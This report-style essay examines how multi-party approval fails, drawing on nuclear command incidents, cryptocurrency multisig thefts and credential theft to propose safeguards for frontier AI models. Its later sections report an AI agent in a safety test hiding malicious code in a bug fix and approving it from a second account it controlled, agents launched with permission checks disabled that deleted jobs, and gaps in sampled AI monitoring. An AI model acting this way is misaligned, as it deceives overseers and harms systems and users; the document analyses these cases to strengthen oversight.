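On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado, displayed a massive Soviet missile attack. Screens at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon showed it too. Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him on board.

The attack was simulated by software running in a test of NORAD's computers, and the software's output somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. The other warning systems reported no launches, which exposed the alarm as false.

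Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that the alarm nearly reached President Jimmy Carter. In his account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, got a call at 3 a.m. reporting 250 Soviet missiles, and then another reporting 2,200. One minute before he meant to ring Carter, he learned in a third call that other systems had detected nothing. Gates heard the story from Brzezinski, but researchers have since questioned it, and the 3 a.m. timing fits the next year's alarm better.

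That alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Some time later the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) found that every command post had judged the data false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts' screens showed different attacks.

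A 46-cent chip and a badly designed message caused the false warnings. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own staff saw nothing wrong.

Engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and on 6 June it produced another false warning of an attack. The data were almost identical to the first set, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). A Pentagon document in the National Security Archive collection shows that NORAD had installed a program to recognise a repeat, but it didn't catch this one immediately. Bomber crews started their engines again. Defense Secretary Harold Brown then told Carter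 that engineers couldn't get the suspected chip to fail under test, but a contractor's later analysis still blamed it.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, attributed the failures of both years to procedural errors and too few checks on outgoing messages. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like a warning, gave its staff a display of outgoing data and built a separate $16 million centre for testing software. Strategic Air Command told duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the sensors' direct feed, under most conditions, before alerting crews. These changes dealt with the known faults, but GAO found in 1985 that false reports had not stopped.

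### How far the false alarms went

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. In 1985 a GAO witness told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, because starting a bomber's engines is a reaction but still several decisions away from an attack. Hart and Goldwater's count of the conferences that officers held to discuss warnings shows how few alarms went further.

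| Conference | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Discuss harmless sensor readings or changes to the sensors | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Evaluate a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Bring in senior officers and start protecting the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | Bring in the president | 0 |

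The process was less orderly than it appears in the table. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident by making clear to everyone that there was no attack. But such a conference automatically triggers other steps. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

Scott Sagan, who warned about the dangers of redundancy, argued that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Eleven weeks before the June alarm, a Soviet training launch from the Kuril Islands had also led to a threat assessment conference. If the 147 possible threats in the table arrived at random, the chance of one arising in any half-hour was about 1 in 180. That is fairly reassuring for a single alarm outside a crisis. During a crisis,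 the threats would not arrive at random, because both sides would be moving forces and watching each other more nervously.

Hart and Goldwater also worried that officers might dismiss a real attack as a false alarm. Officers had recognised the false data, but some confusion followed, and the senators asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of errors. An enemy who could insert a few absurd numbers might lead the staff to distrust their screens just before attacking.

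### Petrov and the sunlit clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite signalled that the United States had launched a missile. Further alerts brought the count to five. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked satellite warnings, reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles and told his superiors that the alarm was false.

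Forden, Podvig and Postol think sunlight caused the false alarm (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000). The Soviet satellite viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to keep reflected sunlight out of the sensors. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up so that high clouds could reflect sunlight into them. This explanation is inferred from the geometry, and it fits with the Soviet Union apparently assigning another satellite the next year to watch the same fields from a very different angle.

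Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The system sent serious alarms up the chain automatically, and there were at least three levels of command above him. Soviet plans at the time called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil before firing. If everyone had believed the satellite warning, the result would probably have been a preliminary order that made retaliation possible. But Petrov could not be sure how his superiors would react, and contradicting the computer took courage. He believed that investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat for a system that had entered service too soon.

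Petrov's reasoning was correct that night, but it would make a poor rule, because a small first strike against command posts might also begin with five missiles. A second satellite at another angle is better protection than an officer's theory about how wars start. Much of what is known about Petrov's theory also comes from his own account.

### Keys that a spy could photograph

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell secrets. He brought a list of the following month's key settings for a cipher machine. USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) recounts how he sold key lists, war plans and technical manuals, and later recruited a friend, his brother and his son. The FBI arrested him in May 1985, more than 17 years after he began.

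The Navy's ciphers depended on a machine and its current key list, and the Soviets obtained both. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American spy ship Pueblo with a KW-7 cipher machine on board. Walker gave the Soviets a KW-7 key list the same month. The armed services knew the Soviets had the machine's design but assumed their messages were safe as long as the Soviets lacked the keys, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Losing the machine should have made them guard the keys more closely, because the keys were the only protection left.

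Another article from the U.S. Naval Institute compares this with German confidence in the Enigma machine. The British captured a complete naval Enigma from a submarine in May 1941, yet Admiral Karl Dönitz's advisers kept assuring him that his submarines' messages were secure. Both navies continued to believe their ciphers were sound despite military setbacks that might have revealed the leaks.

Walker also passed the checks on personnel. He got through the psychological screening for staff with access to nuclear weapons, and his superiors' reports on him were uniformly excellent. He forged papers showing that his security clearance was up to date. He later said that "KMart has better security than the Navy," according to his obituary in The Independent.

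Laura Heath, an army major who studied the Navy's fleet broadcast system, concluded that its design made it effectively impossible to detect or stop a rogue insider. Too many people had access to the keys, and audits could not reveal copying even in theory, according to her abstract, quoted in Schneier's *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (2009). An auditor could confirm that a key list was still in the safe, but could not tell whether anyone had photographed it.

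The Navy's keys expired, so a spy had to keep stealing new ones, and every theft risked exposure. An AI company can limit the damage from a stolen approval key by changing keys often, but it cannot make a stolen copy of a model expire.

How much the Soviets gained is uncertain. Walker said he mostly sold old key lists, which the Navy guarded less closely, and that his handlers wanted only two deliveries a year. Few commentators believe him. Even old keys could have let the Soviets read any messages they had recorded earlier. Reading naval messages would not by itself have let them order a launch. The Navy now handles the sealed codes that authenticate launch orders under a separate directive, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *EKMS-1E* (2017). Walker's son copied documents about the control of nuclear weapons, but no public evidence shows that the ring sold valid launch codes.

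Walker's former wife, not the Navy, exposed him when she reported him to the FBI in November 1984. The agent who interviewed her noted that she was drinking and decided the report needed no follow-up, but a month later a supervisor checking inactive files sent it to the right office. A former military communicator, commenting on a post by Schneier (2005), said that two-person control of cipher material began only after Walker's arrest. The comment is weak evidence for the timing, but the measure makes sense because Walker had relied on being alone with the documents.

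### Briefcases in a coup

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms confined him to his holiday home in Crimea and cut its telephone lines. The officers who carried his nuclear briefcase also lost contact with Moscow. The defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who was one of the plotters, had a second briefcase. The chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had the third. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

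For about three days it was unclear who could authorise a nuclear strike. If any two of the three briefcases were enough, as Wellerstein believes they are in Russia today, Yazov needed only Moiseyev's help. If Gorbachev's was essential, the plotters had made it impossible to order retaliation properly. Most of the public evidence comes from memoirs and interviews, which don't settle the question.

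A 2-of-3 rule is weak when two of the holders work together every day. Isolating the third holder also removes the person most likely to object.

The briefcases only transmitted permission to launch. Officers further down the chain still had to turn that permission into orders and carry them out, and some of those officers reportedly would not have obeyed the plotters. But there is no evidence that the plotters wanted to use nuclear weapons, so the coup never tested these barriers.

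### Ways into the channel

Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, reported that a Pentagon review in the 1990s found a possible way for outsiders to inject a launch order into the Navy's broadcasts to its missile submarines. This weakness led the Navy to adopt its second-source rule for unexpected launch orders. The public evidence for this is mainly Blair's account. Nothing public suggests that anyone exploited the weakness, or that a crew would have accepted an order without valid codes.

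An attacker could do serious harm without forging an order. *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War* (Cimbala, 2022) argues that leaders in a crisis need clear messages, time to think, an accurate view of the other side and a way for both sides to back down. Malicious software that altered or destroyed information could deprive them of all four. Even if the software were meant only to hinder an enemy in organising an attack, it would also make the enemy's intentions harder to read.

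Cimbala cites Blair's argument that warning systems make more errors of both kinds in a crisis, missing real attacks and reporting false ones. Analysts get used to an opponent's routine and may misread unusual movements. Even spying on an opponent's command network could be dangerous then, because the victim may not know whether the intruder is collecting information or preparing to disable the system. Cimbala adds that a country with a smaller arsenal has less room for error, because it could lose most of its missiles in one strike and so might be readier to fire on a doubtful warning.

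His scenarios are hypothetical, but the risk is current because the Pentagon is still moving the nuclear system to internet protocols. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) notes that some people in Washington worry that modernising the system isn't getting enough priority. Delay would keep old equipment in service longer, while haste could introduce new weaknesses before anyone had tested for them.

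### Checks that nobody carried out

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All 12 should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The crews that took the missiles out of storage, moved them and loaded them all failed to check them properly. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which all had dummy warheads.

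A US Air Force bomber mistakenly loaded with nuclear-armed missiles stood overnight without the required guard. It flew to Louisiana the next day and stood there for hours before a ground crew noticed the warheads. Nobody had known they were missing for about 36 hours. Air Force investigators found that staff had replaced the formal system for tracking the missiles with an informal schedule, and that discipline in handling weapons had eroded.

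Suppose five successive checks each miss a live warhead one time in 20. If the checks were independent, all five would fail together about once in 3.2 million flights. Much more likely, each crew relied on the one before, so the first mistake made the later ones probable. This is the shirking that Sagan described, and a sixth check of the same kind would have helped little.

The warheads' locks and safety switches remained in place, so an accidental nuclear explosion was very unlikely. Theft was a more realistic danger while the weapons stood without proper guards. The evidence is strong because the Air Force and outside experts investigated the flight in detail. The National Security Archive lists it alongside a similar lapse, the mistaken transfer of Minuteman nose-cone assemblies to Taiwan in 2006.

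In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base had been sharing answers to their monthly proficiency tests. Investigators discovered the cheating during an inquiry into illegal drugs. They eventually implicated about half the base's launch officers, including some who had known about the cheating and did not report it.

Most of these officers could probably have passed honestly. The pass mark was 90%, but they believed their commanders expected perfect scores and used them to decide promotions. The Air Force removed nine commanders and changed how it tested crews.

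There is no public evidence that the cheating put a weapon at immediate risk. But it made the scores useless as evidence of competence, because a crew that had received the answers could score as well as one that knew the procedures. It also raised doubts about the two-person rule, which depends on each officer being willing to report the other, because officers who had covered for colleagues in an exam might also do so in a launch centre.

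### What the failures had in common

Most of these cases involved a fault or belief that affected several checks at once, much as one loose circuit card cut off contact with 50 missiles in 2010. NORAD sent bad data to three other command posts, the Minot crews trusted one another's work, and the officers at Malmstrom faced the same pressure for perfect scores. None of the cases involved someone guessing a launch code or defeating the lock on a warhead.

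People or equipment outside the affected group usually exposed the problem. At NORAD, direct sensor feeds that bypassed the faulty part of the system revealed the fault. Walker's former wife, who reported him, was not in the Navy. The ground crew at Barksdale who found the mistake had taken no part in loading the bomber, and the drug investigators who uncovered the exam cheating had no stake in the results.

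This suggests that the people who approve a frontier model need separate evidence as well as separate keys. Running separate tests would be like comparing NORAD's screen with the sensors. Suppose a developer's safety report wrongly clears a dangerous model 2% of the time. If every approver relies on that report, the risk of wrongly approving such a model stays at 2% however many of them must sign. Now suppose one approver, whose consent is essential, runs separate tests that wrongly clear a dangerous model 5% of the time. If the errors in the report and the tests are independent, both will clear such a model only 0.1% of the time.

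Secrecy may partly explain why the public cases involve more shared errors than failed locks. A government can hardly hide a bomber crew's mistake once newspapers have reported it, but it has strong reasons to conceal a successful attack on a warhead's lock. The public cases therefore show that shared errors are a serious danger, but they don't show that locks rarely fail.

### What a clean record can prove

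There has been no known unauthorised nuclear detonation in the 81 years since 1945. If the annual chance of one were a constant p, the probability of 81 years without one would be (1 − p)⁸¹. That is 44% if p is 1%, and 5% if p is 3.6%. The record is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk, but it is too short to tell a risk of one in 100 from one in 10,000.

Accidents with weapons give a similar result. Kos and Gibbons cite the Department of Defense's count of 32 "broken arrows", serious accidents such as the loss or accidental launch of a weapon. None caused a nuclear explosion. But even if each accident had a 9% chance of causing one, 32 alike and independent accidents would all pass without a nuclear explosion about one time in 20. Engineers' tests of switches and weak links are far better evidence than the accident record that modern weapons meet the department's one-in-a-million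 limit. No comparable test can show how likely a coup or a patient spy is to succeed.

Secrecy makes the estimate even harder. Another false alarm occurred on 28 May 1980, but the public learned of it only in 2012, when the National Security Archive published Brown's memo to Carter. Before June 1980, even NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by its equipment, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year.

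## How multi-party approval in software has been compromised

Governments can hide a failure in nuclear command for decades, but large cryptocurrency thefts are much harder to hide because every transfer appears on a public ledger and customers want their money back. These thefts are useful evidence for AI because cryptocurrency firms already protect their assets the way some researchers propose to protect frontier models. Several people hold separate keys, and a program acts once enough of them have signed.

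### Three genuine signatures on a false transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion worth of ether, a cryptocurrency, from the exchange Bybit. The ether was in a "cold" wallet, which is kept offline, and moving it required signatures from at least three authorised people.

The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets, but they were giving the thieves control of the whole wallet they were transferring from. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the thieves had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose web interface the signers used. The altered interface showed the signers the transfer they expected while giving them a different transaction to sign. It worked normally for everyone else, so other customers had no reason to raise an alarm.

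In the Bybit theft, three separate signers gave genuine signatures, but they all relied on the same web page to see what they were signing, so the thieves did not need to steal a key.

The signers had a possible second source of information in the hardware wallets they signed with, small devices that hold a key and can have their own screen. But most people could not have read the details of this transaction in the form they took, and Bybit had previously made a legitimate transaction that looked similar. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, chief executive Ben Zhou signed last and said he had not checked the data on his device. A fourth or fifth signer who trusted the same page would probably have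 signed too.

Bybit also had an AI system to detect suspicious withdrawals. A security researcher told Communications of the ACM that such systems mostly look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction the right people have approved can look normal. The AI system was a separate check, but it did not monitor the developer's computer or the interface, where the deception took place.

Rivas and colleagues think designers should assume that people will sign things they can't read. They suggest a simpler wallet that could only transfer money, so that a device could describe each request in plain language. A separate program could also have checked the transaction against fixed rules. An AI company could do the same with requests to move model weights. Each approver's own device would read the model and its destination from the request itself and display both in words. The request form would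 not allow anything more complicated.

### Five keys within one intruder's reach

Ronin is a blockchain, a shared transaction ledger, used by players of the game Axie Infinity. A "bridge" lets them move cryptocurrency between Ronin and other blockchains. In March 2022, a withdrawal from the bridge needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators. On 23 March, thieves obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a currency tied to the dollar.

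The scheme was supposed to be decentralised, so that breaking into one organisation wouldn't be enough. Sky Mavis, the company behind Ronin, controlled four validators, and a separate body, Axie DAO, ran the one that supplied the fifth signature. Ronin's *Back to Building* explains that in November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy demand, Axie DAO allowed it to sign some transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The thieves got into Sky Mavis's systems by deceiving an employee, and the permission let them get the fifth signature as well.

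The thieves only had to get into one company. By contrast, if nine independent validators each had a 2% chance of being compromised, an attacker would control at least five of them in about one in 2.7 million cases.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) called the small number of validators the root cause, and the company later set a long-term goal of more than 100. Adding validators helps only if different organisations run them and none can sign for another. A better measure than the number of keys is the smallest number of organisations an attacker must compromise to collect enough signatures, taking into account every permission one organisation has given another. Ronin appeared to require two, but an attacker needed only one because it could also sign for the other.

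Sky Mavis originally set the threshold at five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network, and raised it to eight after the theft. If each validator is unavailable 5% of the time, an 8-of-9 rule blocks legitimate withdrawals about 7% of the time, compared with once in 30,000 attempts under the old rule. A 7% failure rate was reasonable while the company was rebuilding the bridge, but it would be high for everyday use.

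Sky Mavis didn't notice the theft for six days, until a user complained that they couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. The validators' signatures showed that a withdrawal had enough approvals, but nobody was checking whether the withdrawal made sense. Sky Mavis planned to require human involvement in the largest withdrawals on the new bridge.

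American authorities attributed both thefts to Lazarus, a hacking group that works for the North Korean government. An AI company whose model interests a foreign state should expect similarly patient attackers, who will look for a shared web page or a forgotten permission before they try to break any encryption.

### One key that vouched for everyone

Most approval systems also depend on a login. When someone logs in, an identity system checks who they are and issues a token, a signed digital pass that other services accept as proof. Anyone who can sign tokens can therefore impersonate users without knowing their passwords.

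In May and June 2023 hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens. Microsoft's email service treated each token as proof that Microsoft had checked the user's identity. The hackers got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

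The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official American inquiry, describes several barriers that should have limited the damage. The key the hackers used was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the email service checked tokens let it open company and government accounts too. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. But it stopped replacing its consumer keys that year, after the manual replacement process was linked to a major outage, and it had no automatic alert for old keys. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any account on Microsoft's online email service.

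Microsoft faced a commercial version of the always/never dilemma when it decided to stop replacing keys. It protected the service's availability but left an old key working for two more years. If Bruce Blair was right, Strategic Air Command made a similar choice when it set its missiles' unlocking codes to eight zeros.

A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion on 15 June when it noticed unusual access to its mail. The next day, an alert written by its own staff flagged the same activity, using a log that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had got the key. It published a likely explanation in September 2023, soon realised that it had no evidence for it, and did not correct it until March 2024. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers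 had stolen the key.

The case involved email, but if everyone who approves a model's release logs in through one identity system, a similar theft could defeat the vote no matter how many of them must agree. To prevent this, each approver could sign the request with a key that never leaves a personal device. An intruder with forged tokens could then open the approval page but not produce the signatures. Bybit's signers had such devices and were still deceived by what their screens showed, so securing the screen matters as much as securing the key.

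### A restricted model on its launch day

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company limited access to 12 launch partners and about 40 other organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, based on an unnamed person and documents, that a few people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

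Anthropic at first confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It published more in August in a 186-page Risk Report, which the security blog ai.rud.is summarises in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

| | Bloomberg's reporting, April | Anthropic's statements, April | Anthropic's Risk Report, August |
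|---|---|---|---|
| Who got in | A small forum group, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor | Not stated | Contractors at data-labelling companies |
| How | They used the contractor's access and guessed the model's web address | Possibly through a vendor's systems | A flaw in a data-collection platform gave them an access key |
| For how long | From 7 April until at least 21 April | Not stated | About two weeks |
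| What happened | They used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks | No evidence that anyone reached Anthropic's own systems | Nobody reached the weights or customer data |

The August account fits Bloomberg's in timing, length and the involvement of contractors, so both probably describe the same incident. But ai.rud.is doesn't connect them, and their explanations of how the users got in differ. Both explanations could be true, since a user would need the model's address and a key that worked there.

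Anthropic had carefully chosen which organisations could use Mythos Preview, but a list of approved partners restricts a model only if there is no other way to reach it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* notes that the vendors helped Anthropic develop its models. They therefore had access that did not depend on the partner list.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also quotes a security executive who thought that thousands of people at the partner organisations probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". If 5,000 people have access, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing it in a given month, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will. Approving each partner organisation does little to reduce this risk, because it depends more on the number of people with access than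 on the number of organisations.

Anthropic was slow to detect the access described in August, but contained it within 90 minutes of finding out. The route had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and Mythos Preview ran there without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic lists two-party approval among its controls on model weights, and nothing suggests that this control failed. These users didn't need the weights, because they could send the model requests and read its answers.

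The Risk Report also disclosed a longer failure, in which all the contractors who gave Anthropic feedback on its models used them without these biology classifiers from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people used the models this way, in roughly 133 million exchanges.

The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Blocking requests and raising alarms about them both depended on this one setting, so the failure went unnoticed for 11 months. Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This is reassuring, but a search done afterwards can't prevent misuse and covers only the conversations the company saved.

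### Changes that got past review at xAI

An AI company can change a released model's behaviour without altering its weights. Most chatbots have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before a user's question. One employee can rewrite it in minutes, and the change can affect every user.

In February 2025, users found that the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without approval (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that code reviewers had missed it, eWeek reports. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said Musk had not been involved.

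A second change followed on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, and that its review process "was circumvented".

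xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible or explain how the change had got through, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the new checks would prevent a similar change.

The two failures need different remedies. If xAI's account is right, a reviewer could have stopped the February change but didn't notice the problem, while the May change avoided review altogether. Better reviewers would help with the first, but the second needs a technical lock that blocks unreviewed changes. By promising to make such changes impossible, xAI implied that its employees had been able to change the prompt without authorization.

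Publishing xAI's prompts gives thousands of people outside the company a chance to spot a bad instruction. But they see only the published file, and an employee who can secretly change the live prompt may be able to do so without changing that file. Attestation, in which a protected chip signs a statement of what it is running, could in principle show that the published and live prompts match.

### When models approve each other's work

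Claude already helps review routine changes to Anthropic's software. If another copy of Claude wrote the change, the log lists two parties, but the reviewing copy may only be repeating the judgement of the copy that wrote it.

An AI agent can also deliberately fake a second reviewer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. It had removed Mythos 5's usual safeguards and given the agents internet access. In ten runs, agents acted against real targets online. ai.rud.is describes the most serious case, in which an agent submitted a genuine bug fix containing hidden malicious code to an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to make the change look approved.

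The institute had removed protections that customers' versions of the model have, so the test doesn't show how often a normal agent would do this. It does show that requiring approval from two accounts doesn't ensure that two people are involved. A company would have to tie each approval to a known person, or at least prevent an agent from creating or borrowing accounts that can approve its work.

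A subtler problem is that honest models may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) measured this across more than 350 models, using answers from two public leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

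Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors, which suggests choosing a reviewer from a different developer. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. It also found that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models similar to itself.

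The 60% figure is the chance that two models agree when both are wrong. The risk in an approval system depends instead on the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is. The leaderboards also tested question answering, not code review, and the models are now well over a year old. The studies are good evidence against assuming that models err independently, but a company needs to measure how often its own reviewers are wrong together.

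Planting known flaws in test code could reveal how often reviewers miss the same ones. Suppose there are 200 planted flaws and two model reviewers each miss 20. If their errors were independent, both would miss about two of the same flaws. If they both miss the same ten, the second reviewer catches only half of what the first misses, not the 90% expected from its overall score. A third model with the same weakness might add very little, while a human specialist or an automated test of the finished program might find most of the remaining ten.

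Anthropic also uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models inside the company. The monitors check samples of internal traffic after the event, and a filter passes about 50 cases a week to human researchers. One monitor reads all the extended reasoning from common agent tools. Another samples 25% of the most consequential actions by coding agents but only 0.2% of some other traffic. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

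At that rate, a single harmful request has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the monitor. If an incident involves 100 requests and the monitor samples them independently, the chance that it receives at least one is 18%. It must then recognise the request as harmful, and a monitor closely related to the model it watches may classify the same behaviour as normal. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Outside attacks like this test the monitors better than a record of what they have caught.

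### Approving by habit

One of the best-documented weaknesses of human reviewers is that they pay less attention to requests they see often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who has approved nearly every request so far is unlikely to read the next one closely.

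Hospitals have studied a similar problem for longer. When a doctor orders a drug that may be dangerous for a patient, the hospital's software shows an alert. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review of earlier research, found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many overrides were reasonable because the alert didn't matter for that patient, but doctors who see many irrelevant alerts also learn to dismiss the important ones.

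Real problems are rare, which makes this worse. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Malicious requests to an AI company's approvers should be far rarer than one in 100. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, an approver who handles 60 a day would see one about every 167 working days.

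The approver may not have time to look for it either. If a proper check takes ten minutes, 60 requests take ten hours. Two people would then sign each request after only skimming it, much as each crew at Minot trusted that an earlier crew had checked the missiles.

Attackers can create the fatigue themselves. In September 2022 an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor a request for approval. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one. Uber had two checks, a password and a person's consent, but the intruder could keep asking for consent until the contractor gave it. If someone has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each request, they have a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 50. A limit on repeated requests protects a tired approver just as a limit on wrong codes protects a permissive action link.

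People may also turn off a check that interrupts them too often, and it can then stay off because everyone forgets about it. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks disabled. None of these agents was being monitored, so people found out only after one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

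An AI company should therefore ask people to approve far fewer requests. Software can handle routine ones by enforcing simple rules, such as which machines may load a model, and leave only unusual or irreversible actions to human approvers. An approver who spends ten minutes on each of five requests a day needs less than an hour. Bogus requests would test approvers and also regularly give them something to find. In the baggage experiment, volunteers missed 16% of the tools when one image in ten contained one, about half the rate when one in 100 did. Reviewing a request for access to model weights is a different task from scanning a picture of a suitcase, so the size of the benefit could differ.

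## What can be done once the chain cannot be trusted

A chain of command can become untrustworthy because an outsider has got into it, as the thieves did at Bybit, or because its legitimate leader is giving orders they shouldn't. An organisation can shut out an outsider and replace whatever they stole. Those measures don't stop a bad leader, whose orders come with genuine codes over a working channel. Only other people in the chain can stop those orders, and whether they should is much less clear than it is with an outsider.

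### Shutting an intruder out

Recovery begins when somebody notices the intrusion. At Ronin a user who couldn't withdraw money noticed it, and at Microsoft a customer did, so a company should make it easy for outsiders to reach someone who can act. The next step is to freeze new approvals. The freeze must also cover the list of approvers, because an intruder who fears discovery will try to add a new account before losing the old one. Models already in use can keep running unless the intruder may have altered them.

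The people organising the recovery should assume that the intruder can read their messages. The hacker who broke into Uber in 2022 announced the breach on the company's chat system. Staff need to confirm one another's identities over a separate channel, ideally in person. A video call is no longer good enough, as the engineering firm Arup found in early 2024, when an employee in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants were AI-generated fakes. Ringing a colleague back on a number from a printed list is safer than trusting an incoming call.

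The company should replace its keys only then, since otherwise it may hand a new one to the intruder. If the intruder has too few pieces of a split key to rebuild it, the company can keep the key and issue new pieces, as Shamir described. Otherwise it needs a new key.

The company may not know how many approvers the intruder controls. If the intruder controls two of five, the three honest approvers can still outvote them, but with three the intruder can approve the replacement keys and end the freeze. The authority to rebuild the chain should therefore belong to people who take no part in running it.

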